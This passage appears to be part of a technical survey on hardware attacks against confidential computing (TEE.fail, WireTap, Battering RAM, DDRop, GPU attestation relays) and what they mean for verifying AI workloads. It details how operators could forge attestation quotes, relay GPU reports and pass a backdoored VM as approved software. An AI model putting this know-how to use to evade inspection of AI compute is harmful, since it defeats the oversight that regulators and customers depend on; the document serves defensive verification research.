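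The regulator probably couldn't catch this by asking for new reports at random times, because a VM's requests for reports pass through the hypervisor. The hypervisor could restore the original debug setting before the secure processor answers, then turn debug mode on again a few milliseconds later. It would be more useful to check the firmware versions in the CPU's report, because these attacks don't change them. If the versions predate the fixes, the regulator has no good evidence of what the GPU is computing.

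## WireTap and TEE.fail: attestation keys read from the memory bus

A verifier can guard against the ETH Zurich attacks by requiring recent firmware. This doesn't work against an operator who monitors the connection between the CPU and its memory modules, because that weakness is in the design of the memory encryption. In September and October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two such attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, and used them to steal the keys used for Intel's attestation. Both use a passive interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the signals without altering them.

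### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a key

Addresses travel over the memory bus unencrypted. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who records these addresses can work out in fine detail which parts of its memory an enclave is using. Programmers could already defend against this by writing constant-time code, which reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. Constant-time code also protects against cache attacks like TDXRay.

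Because the encryption is deterministic, writing the same value to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. An attacker using the interposer can therefore also see when a value repeats, even if the code is constant-time.

This can expose a signing key. Intel's enclaves sign quotes with ECDSA, the scheme that *TDXdown* attacked. For each signature, the signer picks a fresh secret number k and publishes two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates r from k in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse, and then computes

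s = (h + r × d) ÷ k mod n

Here h is a hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public prime. An attacker normally knows everything except k and d. If they learn k, they can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r mod n

To calculate r, the signer multiplies a point on a curve by k. Software often speeds this up with a small table of precomputed multiples. A table with four entries, numbered 0 to 3, lets the software process k two bits at a time. If k is 45, or 101101 in binary, the software splits it into 10, 11 and 01 and uses entries 2, 3 and 1.

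A careful programmer makes the routine read all four entries every time and keep only one, so the addresses don't reveal which one it kept. But suppose the routine always puts that entry in the same working location, which it also used when it first filled the table. The interposer then records the following, with two characters standing for each block of ciphertext.

| Stage | Ciphertexts at the working location | What the attacker learns |
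|---|---|---|
| Filling the table | B7, 2E, 94, D1 | These represent entries 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| Signing | 94, D1, 2E | The routine used entries 2, 3 and 1 |

The attacker hasn't decrypted anything, but now knows that k = 2 × 16 + 3 × 4 + 1 = 45. If n = 101, h = 20, r = 5 and s = 36, the private key is

d = (36 × 45 − 20) ÷ 5 mod 101 = 320 mod 101 = 17

Real signatures use much larger numbers, but Chuang and colleagues outline the same procedure for TEE.fail. They built a dictionary from the table's ciphertexts, then used it to identify each value the routine selected. One signing operation was enough because it exposed all of k, whereas *TDXdown* had to combine many signatures that each leaked a few bits.

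This method can't read most data. Intel's notice on TEE.fail describes the target as low-entropy data, meaning data with few possible values. Model weights are probably safe, because a 128-bit block holds several weights, with too many possible combinations for an attacker to build a dictionary of them all. The method mainly threatens keys, when the software that uses them handles a few recognizable values in an order that depends on the key.

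### What the attacks required

WireTap's interposer cost less than $1,000 in second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Chuang and colleagues also spent less than $1,000 on TEE.fail, even though it had to work with newer DDR5 memory, and they say a hobbyist could do the same. They trace an earlier estimate of about $170,000 to Lee and colleagues. The lower cost matters because some projects that rely on TEEs had argued that physical attacks required expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

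*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), a later study of interposers, points out that earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, because cheap second-hand instruments couldn't keep up with the normal speed. Someone inspecting the server in person would probably notice this, but a remote verifier probably wouldn't, because the machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked still had the attestation status "UpToDate".

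The attacker also needs control of the host's software. An interposer can capture data only when they travel to or from the memory modules, and the CPU keeps data in its caches whenever it can. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, which with DDR5 means 16 channels, and the TEE.fail equipment could monitor only one. Chuang and colleagues therefore modified the operating system's kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel, and they controlled the enclave's execution closely enough to know when to capture them. Unlike a burglar or a remote intruder, the data center's operator has both this control and physical access.

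Extracting a key doesn't take long. *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap takes about 45 minutes. A news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. These figures may not measure the same thing, and presumably neither includes the time to prepare the server.

According to Intel, WireTap applied to third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the method to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, which were all the generations with TDX on sale at the time. TEE.fail itself reports experiments on fifth-generation Xeons and on AMD's Zen 5.

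### Forged quotes

WireTap extracted the attestation key that an SGX machine uses to sign quotes. TEE.fail extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is one level higher in Intel's signing chain. With it, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own attestation keys for both SGX and TDX.

TEE.fail demonstrated this with TDX quotes signed on hardware that doesn't support TDX. The quotes contained measurements that no real VM could have, because it is infeasible to find software that produces a chosen hash. Intel's verification library still accepted the quotes as "UpToDate", its highest level of trust.

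The library was working correctly. As with Foreshadow, a genuine key had signed the quotes, and nothing in them showed that someone had copied the key. A verifier's nonce doesn't help, because anyone who holds the key can sign a new quote for each nonce. Comparing the measurements with reference values would catch impossible ones, but someone trying to cheat would copy the measurements of approved software.

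Intel is unlikely to learn of the theft and revoke the key, because a passive interposer doesn't change anything that attestation measures and the operator can remove it afterward. Each certificate belongs to one machine, though, so a verifier might notice the same certificate in quotes that supposedly come from several servers. An operator who wanted to misrepresent a large data center might therefore need to steal a key from each server, which would take more work but not a new kind of attack.

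TCB recovery is also less useful here than it was after Foreshadow. Foreshadow's patch closed the leak before Intel renewed its keys, but an interposer could read the new keys the same way it read the old ones.

### BuilderNet and Secret Network

Chuang and colleagues also examined applications in use. They used the same forgery to pass Nvidia's GPU attestation while running AI software outside any TEE, and to defeat a blockchain service called BuilderNet.

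BuilderNet's participants collect pending transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and assemble them into blocks. It handles millions of dollars in value each month. Anyone who sees those transactions early could profit by front-running, which means trading just ahead of someone else's order. BuilderNet uses TDX to hide the transactions from its operators. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and front-run users without detection.

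Secret Network, the privacy blockchain whose master key *SGX.Fail* had extracted three years earlier, was still giving every validator the same master key. WireTap obtained the network's keys with forged quotes. For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues chose to attack Secret's own enclave instead of using their stolen PCK. They watched the enclave's memory, extracted the private key it used for key exchange, and used that to obtain the master key.

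The second method is more worrying because even if Intel stopped its signing enclaves from leaking anything, an operator could still use an interposer to attack the application's keys.

### AMD and Ciphertext Hiding

On earlier AMD chips, a malicious hypervisor could look for repeated ciphertexts without an interposer, because it could read a confidential VM's encrypted memory directly. Researchers built several attacks that used this access. AMD published guidance for programmers in 2022 and later added Ciphertext Hiding to block such reads. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, an introduction to the technology (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), Ciphertext Hiding removes the leak on current chips where it is turned on.

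That is true for an attacker who has only software access. But the memory controller still sends the ciphertext to the memory modules, and an interposer can record it on the way. Chuang and colleagues tested this on a Zen 5 EPYC processor, which supports Ciphertext Hiding, and extracted signing keys from a confidential VM running OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code.

The consequences for a verifier are less serious on AMD than on Intel, because TEE.fail did not obtain AMD's attestation key. As with SKYFALL, a verifier can still trust a report about what a VM loaded if the firmware is recent enough to rule out attacks like Fabricked. But it can't assume that keys inside the VM are secret, possibly including the key that authenticates the VM's connection to the verifier.

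### Why microcode cannot repair the encryption

Microcode can change how a processor carries out some instructions, which is how Intel fixed Foreshadow, but memory encryption happens in separate circuits. According to Intel (2026), the encryption engine sits between the chip and its external memory, so every line of data passes through it. Software can choose between a key of its own, the machine's general key and no encryption. None of these options makes repeated data look different each time. Intel says future chips may support additional modes, but it told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't add one to the current engine.

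Intel does use encryption that avoids repetition on the link between processors in the same servers. Johnson and colleagues describe how this link encrypts enclave data with a counter-based scheme, which also protects against replay. Counters are easier to manage on a link because each message crosses it once. Data in memory can stay there indefinitely, so the processor would have to store a separate counter for every line. A terabyte of memory contains roughly 16 billion lines of 64 bytes. A 64-bit counter for each would take up space equal to an eighth of the memory, even without an integrity tree.

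TDX's optional integrity check doesn't help either, since it detects changes to data and a passive interposer makes none. Intel stores the check's 28-bit code in space that the memory would otherwise use for error correction, and acknowledges that this reduces reliability. That space probably has little room left for a counter.

Programmers can protect some data themselves. A news report quoted in a comment under Schneier's post describes the researchers' stopgap of putting a 64-bit counter with a random starting value next to every 64 bits of data. Each 128-bit block then differs from the last, even if the data are the same. This doubles the memory the data need and requires rewriting each program. Intel could in principle use this method in its signing enclaves, and application developers could use it for their most sensitive keys, but it would be impractical for a whole confidential VM.

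*TEE Anchor* (2026) also identifies deterministic encryption as a major root cause and concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not currently realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favor of TDX after that generation of processors. Intel will then need somewhere else to keep the keys that sign TDX quotes. If the replacement for SGX also handles those keys in ordinary memory with the same encryption, an attacker with an interposer could still extract them.

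### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't consider these attacks to be flaws in their products. Intel's notice on TEE.fail says physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. Intel had already declined to give WireTap a vulnerability number because its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, also because physical attacks are out of scope.

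The usual justification for excluding physical attacks is that a cloud company has two roles. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the company can be trusted as the physical host of the machine but not as the operator of the hypervisor. This makes sense if the likely attacker is an outsider or a rogue administrator who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, since the data center's locks and guards can deal with physical intruders. Protecting a running server against the people who possess it would be much more expensive. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that it would require the anti-tamper mechanisms of hardware security modules, the devices that banks and others use to store keys. Asad and colleagues conclude that TEE.fail and similar attacks confirm that the vendors were right to exclude physical attacks.

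The two roles are hard to separate in practice. Asad and colleagues list data center technicians with access to switched-off hardware as untrusted under SEV-SNP. They exclude interposers because these require possession of a running machine. But a technician could install an interposer while a server is off and leave it for someone else to use.

Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the vendors had disclaimed physical attacks, but object that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Schneier more bluntly calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server in any location, as long as it presents a trusted attestation status, and the operator can attach any device to that server. Since the disclosure, several projects have begun to check where servers are located.

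The vendors are right about what they promised, but AMD's 2020 argument that such attacks need considerable local access and resources is weaker now. The resources cost less than $1,000, and someone who owns the server can easily get local access.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for certifying proprietary software without disclosing it, cites TEE.fail as a reason to keep the machine that produces the evidence away from anyone with an incentive to cheat. It recommends a neutral host, preferably a cloud provider whose data centers outsiders can't easily enter or even locate. An auditor could follow this advice for its own software, but doing so is much harder for the AI servers under inspection, because they often belong to the company or government that the auditor is checking.

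## Passing Nvidia attestation with another machine's GPU

An operator can pass Nvidia's attestation while running a customer's work outside any TEE. The operator needs a stolen CPU attestation key and access to a genuine Nvidia GPU somewhere else. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this after reading Intel's keys from the memory bus, without having to break any of Nvidia's keys.

### The dstack demonstration

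They targeted dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network, a blockchain-based computing project. Developers use dstack to run containers (packaged applications) in TDX virtual machines with few changes to their code. The evidence for an AI application built this way is a TDX quote for the VM and an Nvidia report for the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues signed the quote with their stolen key. They couldn't forge the Nvidia report, so they took a genuine one from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as coming from their own machine. Two dstack applications then passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, documents containing code that users can run, and the other is a front end for a language model. Users of either would have seen valid evidence that their data was private, even though the operator could read all of it.

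The Nvidia report in this attack was accurate, but it did not show which machine the GPU was in. A nonce is only a number, so an operator can forward it to a GPU in another building, which is called a relay attack.

Normally the software in the confidential VM supplies the missing link between the GPU and the CPU by passing on the report of the GPU it is using. The verifier trusts that software because of the CPU's quote. If the quote is forged, the verifier is trusting software that isn't running.

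### The messages in a relay

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), which predates TEE.fail, shows how much the verifier depends on the VM. CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested TDX virtual machines with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud. Intel's service for checking a CPU and a GPU together did not work there at the time because of compatibility problems, so the team chained the two attestations by hand and published each step.

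CENSUS did not try a relay. The table shows its procedure on an honest machine, and then how an operator with a stolen CPU key could fit a relay into it.

| Step | Honest machine | Operator with a stolen CPU key |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier sends a nonce | The VM creates a key pair and a certificate | An ordinary server does the same |
| The machine returns a CPU quote | The quote holds the VM's measurements, the nonce and a hash of the certificate | The operator copies the measurements of approved software into a forged quote and adds the nonce and the hash of its own certificate |
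| The verifier opens an encrypted connection, using the certificate | The connection ends inside the VM | The connection ends in the operator's server |
| The verifier asks for GPU evidence | The VM's own GPU signs a report | The server forwards the challenge to a distant GPU and returns that GPU's report |
| The verifier checks the result from Nvidia's attestation service | The result is valid | The result is also valid |
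| The verifier uploads its workload | The workload runs in the VM and on its GPU | The workload runs unprotected, and the distant GPU never receives it |

Only the second step involves forgery. After that, the verifier has an encrypted connection to the operator's server but treats it as a connection to a confidential VM, so it accepts whatever GPU evidence arrives through that connection.

The operator can rent the distant GPU and doesn't need to attack it. A customer who rents a confidential GPU controls the VM attached to it, and can get a signed report from the GPU with any nonce. In principle, one rented GPU could supply reports for many false servers, although a verifier who compared the certificates would see that the reports all came from the same GPU.

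In CENSUS's procedure, the server chose the nonce for the GPU's report. A dishonest server might therefore have been able to reuse an earlier report, at least until the token Nvidia's service issued for that report expired. A verifier can prevent this reuse by choosing the nonce itself, but this would not stop the relay.

CENSUS also found that the GPU's report gives no assurance about the Nvidia driver. The GPU signs hashes of its firmware, including the part the driver loads, but not of the driver itself. A malicious driver could tamper with the encrypted session between the VM and the GPU. CENSUS concluded that the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver. If the CPU's quote is forged, the verifier therefore has no evidence about the driver either.

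On AMD hosts, an operator could presumably run the same relay with a forged measurement. Fabricked and Mior produced forged measurements on unpatched machines without stealing a key.

### The same problem in attested TLS

Research on encrypted connections has found a similar gap. TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on fresh keys and the server normally presents a certificate to prove its identity. In attested TLS, the server also provides attestation evidence so that the client can check what software the server is running.

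*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyzes two designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both send the attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. The client can then verify the software but not whose server it is running on. Usama and Peg (2026) explain in conference slides that the measurements don't cover the server's hostname either, so an attacker can divert the client to a different data center. This matters mainly because TEEs aren't all equally safe. The attacker might have physical access to the second machine and be able to use an interposer there.

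Diversion attacks have a known fix, but relay attacks remain possible after it. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways to bind evidence to a connection during the handshake. Four use a single value: the client's TLS nonce, a separate nonce for attestation, a value that TLS can derive early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three are combinations. The researchers modeled each in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, and found that all seven allowed relays.

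CoCoS, a confidential computing system for AI, used one of the combinations. It put the following value in the user data field of the CPU's report:

user data = hash(server's public key ‖ attestation nonce)

The attacker first extracts the short-lived private key of a genuine confidential VM. When a client connects to the attacker, the attacker forwards the client's nonce to the VM and receives evidence containing the nonce and the VM's public key. The attacker passes this evidence to the client and uses the extracted private key to complete the handshake. The evidence is genuine, but the client now shares its encryption keys with the attacker.

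In the article *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026), Van Lare, an engineering executive at Anjuna, attributes the failure to timing. The VM produces its evidence before there is a key to encrypt the application's data, so the evidence cannot refer to that key. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake and binding the evidence to a secret that both sides share. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead uses attestation to show that the server's contribution to the current key exchange came from inside the protected VM, and leaves the server's identity to a separate check.

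The flaw in CoCoS was listed as CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, and to get the private key an attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient execution attack. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* announces a new design that ties the evidence to the TLS session. In September 2026, another vendor, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI vulnerable.

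Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with those of other attacks and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison isn't very informative, because TEE.fail is clearly harmful but has no score. The relay on CoCoS also works only after another attack has extracted the private key.

None of this research tested GPU reports, but it is good evidence that the problem on dstack is general. In both cases, a verifier checks two things that are each valid but has no proof that they belong to the same machine. CENSUS's quote contained a nonce and a hash of the server's certificate, much like the value in CoCoS, so anyone who extracted the certificate's private key might have been able to relay the quote.

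### Repairs that rely on the CPU's signature

The obvious fix is to put the GPU's evidence inside the CPU's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a computing network in which each machine puts its Nvidia report, along with details about the machine, in the user data field of its TDX quote. The field has only 64 bytes, so it presumably holds a hash. The network also requires later attestation requests for a VM to come from the same internet address, which makes the VM harder to move.

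If the CPU is sound, this stops an outsider from swapping in another machine's GPU report after the VM has produced its quote. But software in the VM decides what goes into the field. Sardar and colleagues note that AMD's firmware signs this data without interpreting it, and TDX also accepts whatever the VM supplies. The signature therefore proves only that the VM provided the value. An operator who has the CPU's attestation key can forge a quote containing the distant GPU's report, and the verifier will see a single combined proof.

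A stricter design would bind both reports to the encrypted session between the VM and the GPU. The VM would put a hash of the session's key exchange in its quote, the GPU would include the same hash in its report, and the verifier would compare them. Nvidia would have to change what the GPU signs. If the CPU were uncompromised, the verifier would no longer depend on the VM's software to choose the right GPU report. The GPU's location would also matter little, since only that GPU and the VM would have the session's keys.

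This too would fail after a key theft. The operator controls the VM attached to the rented GPU, so they can look up the hash of its session and copy it into the forged quote. The hashes would match, even though the session would end in the rented VM, not the one the quote describes.

Combined attestation services have the same weakness. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on many confidential VMs, includes GPU evidence in a combined report for each machine and treats the CPU as the "attestation trust anchor". One service can check both parts under one policy, which should prevent mistakes such as forgetting to check the GPU. But the service receives the same evidence as a careful verifier, so it would accept the same forgeries. It is also another party to trust. CENSUS advises clients to compare the token from Intel's service with the original quote, and reported a bug in testing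 that showed why this comparison is needed.

Van Lare recommends attesting a VM first and then giving it a secret, which it uses to authenticate its later connections. A relay fails because a machine that has not passed attestation never gets the secret. Van Lare explicitly assumes that the hardware's root of trust is sound, so the scheme does not stop an operator who can forge a quote, who would pass attestation and receive the secret.

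### Direct device assignment

With direct device assignment, a trusted component on the CPU's side would check the GPU's identity. The CPU could then report which GPU is attached, so this information would not have to come from the VM's software.

The verifier would still learn this from the CPU's report, so an operator who had stolen the attestation key could name any GPU. The repair could only work against a stolen key if the GPU's own report also identified the CPU at the other end of its connection. A report from a rented GPU would then identify the cloud provider's CPU. It would not match a quote signed with a key from the operator's own CPU, because Intel's certificate ties each key to one chip. To pass attestation, the operator would need either a key from the rented server or a suitable GPU in their own server. It is unclear whether the GPU's report will identify the CPU in Nvidia's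 implementation.

### Lists of known GPUs

A verifier can do something similar now by listing a server's GPUs by certificate and rejecting reports from all others. This stops an operator from relaying a rented GPU's report, even if they have the CPU's attestation key, since that key can't produce a GPU's signature.

The list has to be specific, because if it contains every GPU in a large public cloud, the operator might be able to rent one that is on it. Recording each GPU together with the CPU it is attached to would be better. According to *TEE Anchor*, a list of CPUs is still useful after a key theft, because a quote forged with one chip's stolen key cannot pass as a quote from another chip. Chuang and colleagues suggest limiting such a list to CPUs in places known to be physically secure.

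The lists fail if the operator steals the key of a listed CPU and has the listed GPU in the same machine. The operator can then put the GPU in confidential mode, collect a genuine report from it, and forge the quote that identifies the software using it, all without a relay. Relays mainly help operators who have no confidential GPUs, such as the host of a small blockchain service, rather than companies with a data center full of them.

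With the evidence that GPUs provide today, only the lists among these repairs stop the dstack relay after a key theft. But a verifier can't use them to tell what a listed GPU is computing.

### Nvidia's response

Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers told Nvidia about their findings in June 2025. Nvidia acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a public statement.

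Nvidia can't prevent the theft of Intel's keys. Revoking the certificate of a GPU used in a relay would do little, because the GPU is genuine and the operator can rent another. Nvidia could make relays harder by having the GPU's report identify the session or the CPU it serves. Asad and Grunseid, writing about Blackwell systems in 2026, still describe a verifier that checks a TDX quote together with an Nvidia report.

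## Battering RAM and DDRop: interposers that alter memory

The interposers used in WireTap and TEE.fail only record what passes between the CPU and its memory. An operator who can also change the memory's contents doesn't need to steal a key, because they can alter the records the CPU relies on so that it signs a false report with its own key. Researchers at KU Leuven and several other universities have published three attacks that alter memory: BadRAM in December 2024, Battering RAM in September 2025 and DDRop in September 2026.

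### Memory aliasing and BadRAM

The rules that protect a confidential VM's memory apply to addresses. AMD's RMP, for example, records an owner for each page address. This works only if every address leads to a different memory cell. When two addresses lead to the same cell (memory aliasing), an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address.

BadRAM created aliases by making a memory module misreport its size. Each module has a small chip that describes the module to the processor at startup, and the researchers changed what this chip reported. Suppose a module with 16 gigabytes claims to have 32. The CPU then uses an extra address bit, which the module ignores, so

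memory cell = address mod 16 GB

Addresses 3 GB and 19 GB now lead to the same cell. If a confidential VM owns the page at 3 GB, the RMP stops the hypervisor from writing there. But the RMP has a separate entry for 19 GB, which assigns that page to the hypervisor, so the hypervisor can use that address to copy the VM's ciphertext and put it back later.

SEV-SNP was designed to deny the hypervisor this kind of write access. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025), a doctoral thesis by a member of the BadRAM team, explains that the aliases restored that access and let the team forge attestation reports. The equipment cost about $10, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*.

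BadRAM doesn't always require physical access. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists two other routes: full privileges on a server whose modules don't lock their size data, and control over the root of trust for BIOS updates. AMD rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10 and released firmware for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC chips that checks for aliases at startup. The attestation report now includes a bit showing that the check has finished since the last reset and found no aliases. SGX and TDX already had a similar check, which Wilke credits with stopping the attack on Intel's chips.

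### Battering RAM

A check at startup can't detect an alias that appears later. Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves normally while the machine boots. Once the operator switches it on, it redirects requests for protected addresses to memory the operator controls. According to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*, the interposer cost $50 and worked only with DDR4 memory.

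The attack gave the researchers arbitrary access to plaintext in SGX's protected memory. On SEV-SNP, it broke attestation on fully patched systems. The results differ because the two designs use encryption keys differently.

Server SGX encrypts all enclaves' memory with a single key. In principle, an operator can save the ciphertext of a victim's page, later assign the same physical address to their own enclave, and put the ciphertext back. Because the key and address both match, the CPU decrypts the victim's data for the operator's enclave. The operator can also use this method in reverse to write data of their choice into the victim's memory.

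SEV-SNP gives each VM its own key, so one VM would decrypt another's ciphertext into noise. The operator can still write old ciphertext back to its original address, including old versions of the records that the AMD Secure Processor keeps about each VM. Battering RAM therefore in effect made BadRAM work again on machines that had AMD's fix.

An attacker with access to all SGX memory should be able to read the enclaves that hold Intel's signing keys, and could use a copied key to sign quotes for software running anywhere. On AMD, the signing key stays in the secure processor, so the operator can get false reports only from a machine with the interposer installed. The verifier can't exclude such machines by requiring recent firmware, as it could with Fabricked, because fully patched machines have the same weakness.

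AMD had fixed BadRAM but declined to fix Battering RAM. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledges that the attack could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of VMs, but says AMD plans no mitigations because the attack is outside its published threat model. There may have been little AMD could do anyway. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can remove the vulnerability, and KU Leuven (2025) attributes it to the hardware architecture.

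Intel also called the attack out of scope, but said that Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key, a feature of some Xeon processors, can provide additional protection. Using separate keys should make it harder to read one tenant's data through another tenant's enclave. But the feature doesn't provide freshness, so an operator could still replay old data under the same key.

Battering RAM left open whether the same approach would work on TDX. Intel's notice on TEE.fail describes Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeons with DDR4 memory, and Intel introduced TDX with the fourth generation, which uses DDR5. The researchers expected that a more advanced interposer might work on DDR5 too.

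### How DDRop discards a write

DDR5 changed how the CPU sends commands to memory, which made it impractical to redirect addresses with an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that they could get a similar effect by making the memory module discard writes. A DDR5 module checks commands for transmission errors, discards faulty ones, and alerts the CPU. DDRop's interposer causes such an error in a write command and blocks the alert, so the CPU continues as if the write had succeeded.

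The old ciphertext stays in memory at its original address, encrypted with the right key, so it decrypts as valid data. If the program that counts password attempts lowered its counter from three to two, an attacker could discard that update, and the program would still find three the next time the CPU fetched the counter from memory.

TDX's optional MAC doesn't prevent this, because the old MAC stays in memory with the old data and still matches it.

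The parts for one interposer cost $159 when bought for a batch of ten, not counting research or assembly. The interposer is a compact board that runs at the memory's normal speed and can be installed in minutes. The rest of the attack runs in software and requires control of the hypervisor and BIOS. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 memory and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas TEE.fail only read data.

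### Access to all physical memory

Discarding arbitrary writes would mostly crash the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues instead discarded the writes that initialize TDX's secure page tables.

These tables map the addresses a confidential VM uses to physical memory. The hypervisor manages such tables on an ordinary server, but TDX gives this job to the TDX module, because a hypervisor that could edit the tables could secretly swap one page of a VM's memory for another. The tables are stored in main memory, and the CPU encrypts them with their VM's key.

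When a VM needs another page table, the hypervisor supplies a page of memory and the TDX module fills it with empty entries. In the attack, the operator starts their own confidential VM and arranges for the supplied page to already contain prepared ciphertext. The ciphertext has to match that VM's key and the page's address, so the VM presumably produces it by writing to the page beforehand. The interposer then discards the module's writes. When the CPU next reads the table, it decrypts the leftover ciphertext and treats the result as page table entries.

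The operator chose those entries, so the operator's VM can now map its own memory to any physical address in the machine. The researchers say this step works every time. It resembles Fabricked, in which AMD's secure processor initialized the RMP but its writes never reached memory.

### The two integrity modes

The new mappings let the operator's VM reach other VMs' memory and the control structures where the TDX module keeps records about each VM. How much damage the operator's VM can do there depends on which of two modes TDX is using.

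Logical integrity, the default, relies on the memory controller's tags, which keep outside software from accessing confidential VMs' memory. But a tag doesn't identify which VM owns a line of memory, so it doesn't stop one confidential VM from overwriting another's data.

Cryptographic integrity adds the 28-bit MAC. The MAC covers values that depend on the VM's key, so if one VM overwrites another's line, the check fails when the owner reads it. Wilke cautions that a MAC this short, with about 268 million possible values, is secure only with protection against brute-force guessing.

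| What the operator does | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves old entries in their own VM's page table | Works | Works |
| Turns on debug mode for a victim's VM | Works, with a 50% chance per attempt | Blocked |
| Gives their own VM a false measurement | Works | Works |

### Turning on a victim's debug mode

Like SEV-SNP, TDX has a debug mode that lets the hypervisor access a VM's memory. A flag in the VM's control structure records whether debug mode is on.

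De Meulemeester and colleagues used their own VM to overwrite the part of a victim's control structure that contains this flag. As with Fabricked, the new contents decrypt to noise under the victim's key, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning the flag on. If attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand. With the flag on, the team copied the victim's memory in plaintext.

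Afterward, they restored the original ciphertext. Deterministic encryption makes this simple. Suppose the original ciphertext is C. When the operator's VM reads it, the CPU decrypts it with the wrong key and returns a meaningless value, D(C). If the VM saves that value and later writes it back to the same address, the CPU encrypts it with the same wrong key, and

E(D(C)) = C

The control structure is then exactly as it was. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status shows no sign of the change.

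A cloud customer has good reason to want cryptographic integrity, because it blocks this attack. It is much less useful to a regulator inspecting the operator's own AI work, because the operator isn't attacking anyone else's workload and can forge a measurement in either mode.

### Forging a measurement

The operator can change their own VM's control structure more precisely. The CPU encrypts this structure with the VM's key, so the VM can write meaningful data into it through the false page table. Cryptographic integrity checks don't detect the change, because the write uses the right key and the CPU computes a correct MAC for the new contents.

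De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced the launch measurement of a VM they controlled with that of a legitimate workload. When the VM requested an attestation report, the TDX module returned a valid one containing the false measurement. A VM with a backdoor could therefore pass remote attestation as the legitimate workload.

The launch measurement fills only one of the five measurement registers, but forging it is probably enough to fake the other four, which the VM's own software extends. The locked launch register was supposed to rule out malicious firmware. Once its value is forged, malicious firmware can extend the other registers with the hashes that the approved kernel and applications would have produced, and then load something else.

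Unlike an attack that uses a stolen key, DDRop can mislead a verifier about what a VM is running even though the quote comes from the CPU it identifies. The machine is fully patched, the key has never left it, and the VM that requested the report is running inside TDX.

DDRop is less convenient than a stolen key for an operator who wants to cheat for a long time, because it has to interfere with memory each time it sets up a false page table. Someone who has copied a key can remove the interposer and go on signing quotes. With DDRop, an operator would need an interposer in each server that runs unapproved software, and would have to leave it there or reinstall it for later launches. The interposers cost $159 each, which is negligible for someone who can afford AI servers. The greater risk is that an unannounced physical inspection could expose them, although a small board that runs at full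 speed is harder to spot than the equipment for TEE.fail.

### A genuine GPU beside a false measurement

Nvidia's design suggests the following consequences for GPUs, which the DDRop experiments did not demonstrate. The dstack relay needed a report from a GPU in another computer because the operator's software ran outside any TEE. After a DDRop attack, the operator has a working confidential VM with a false measurement. The hypervisor should be able to assign this VM a local GPU in confidential mode, as it would for an honest customer. The GPU would exchange session keys with the driver in that VM and sign a genuine report.

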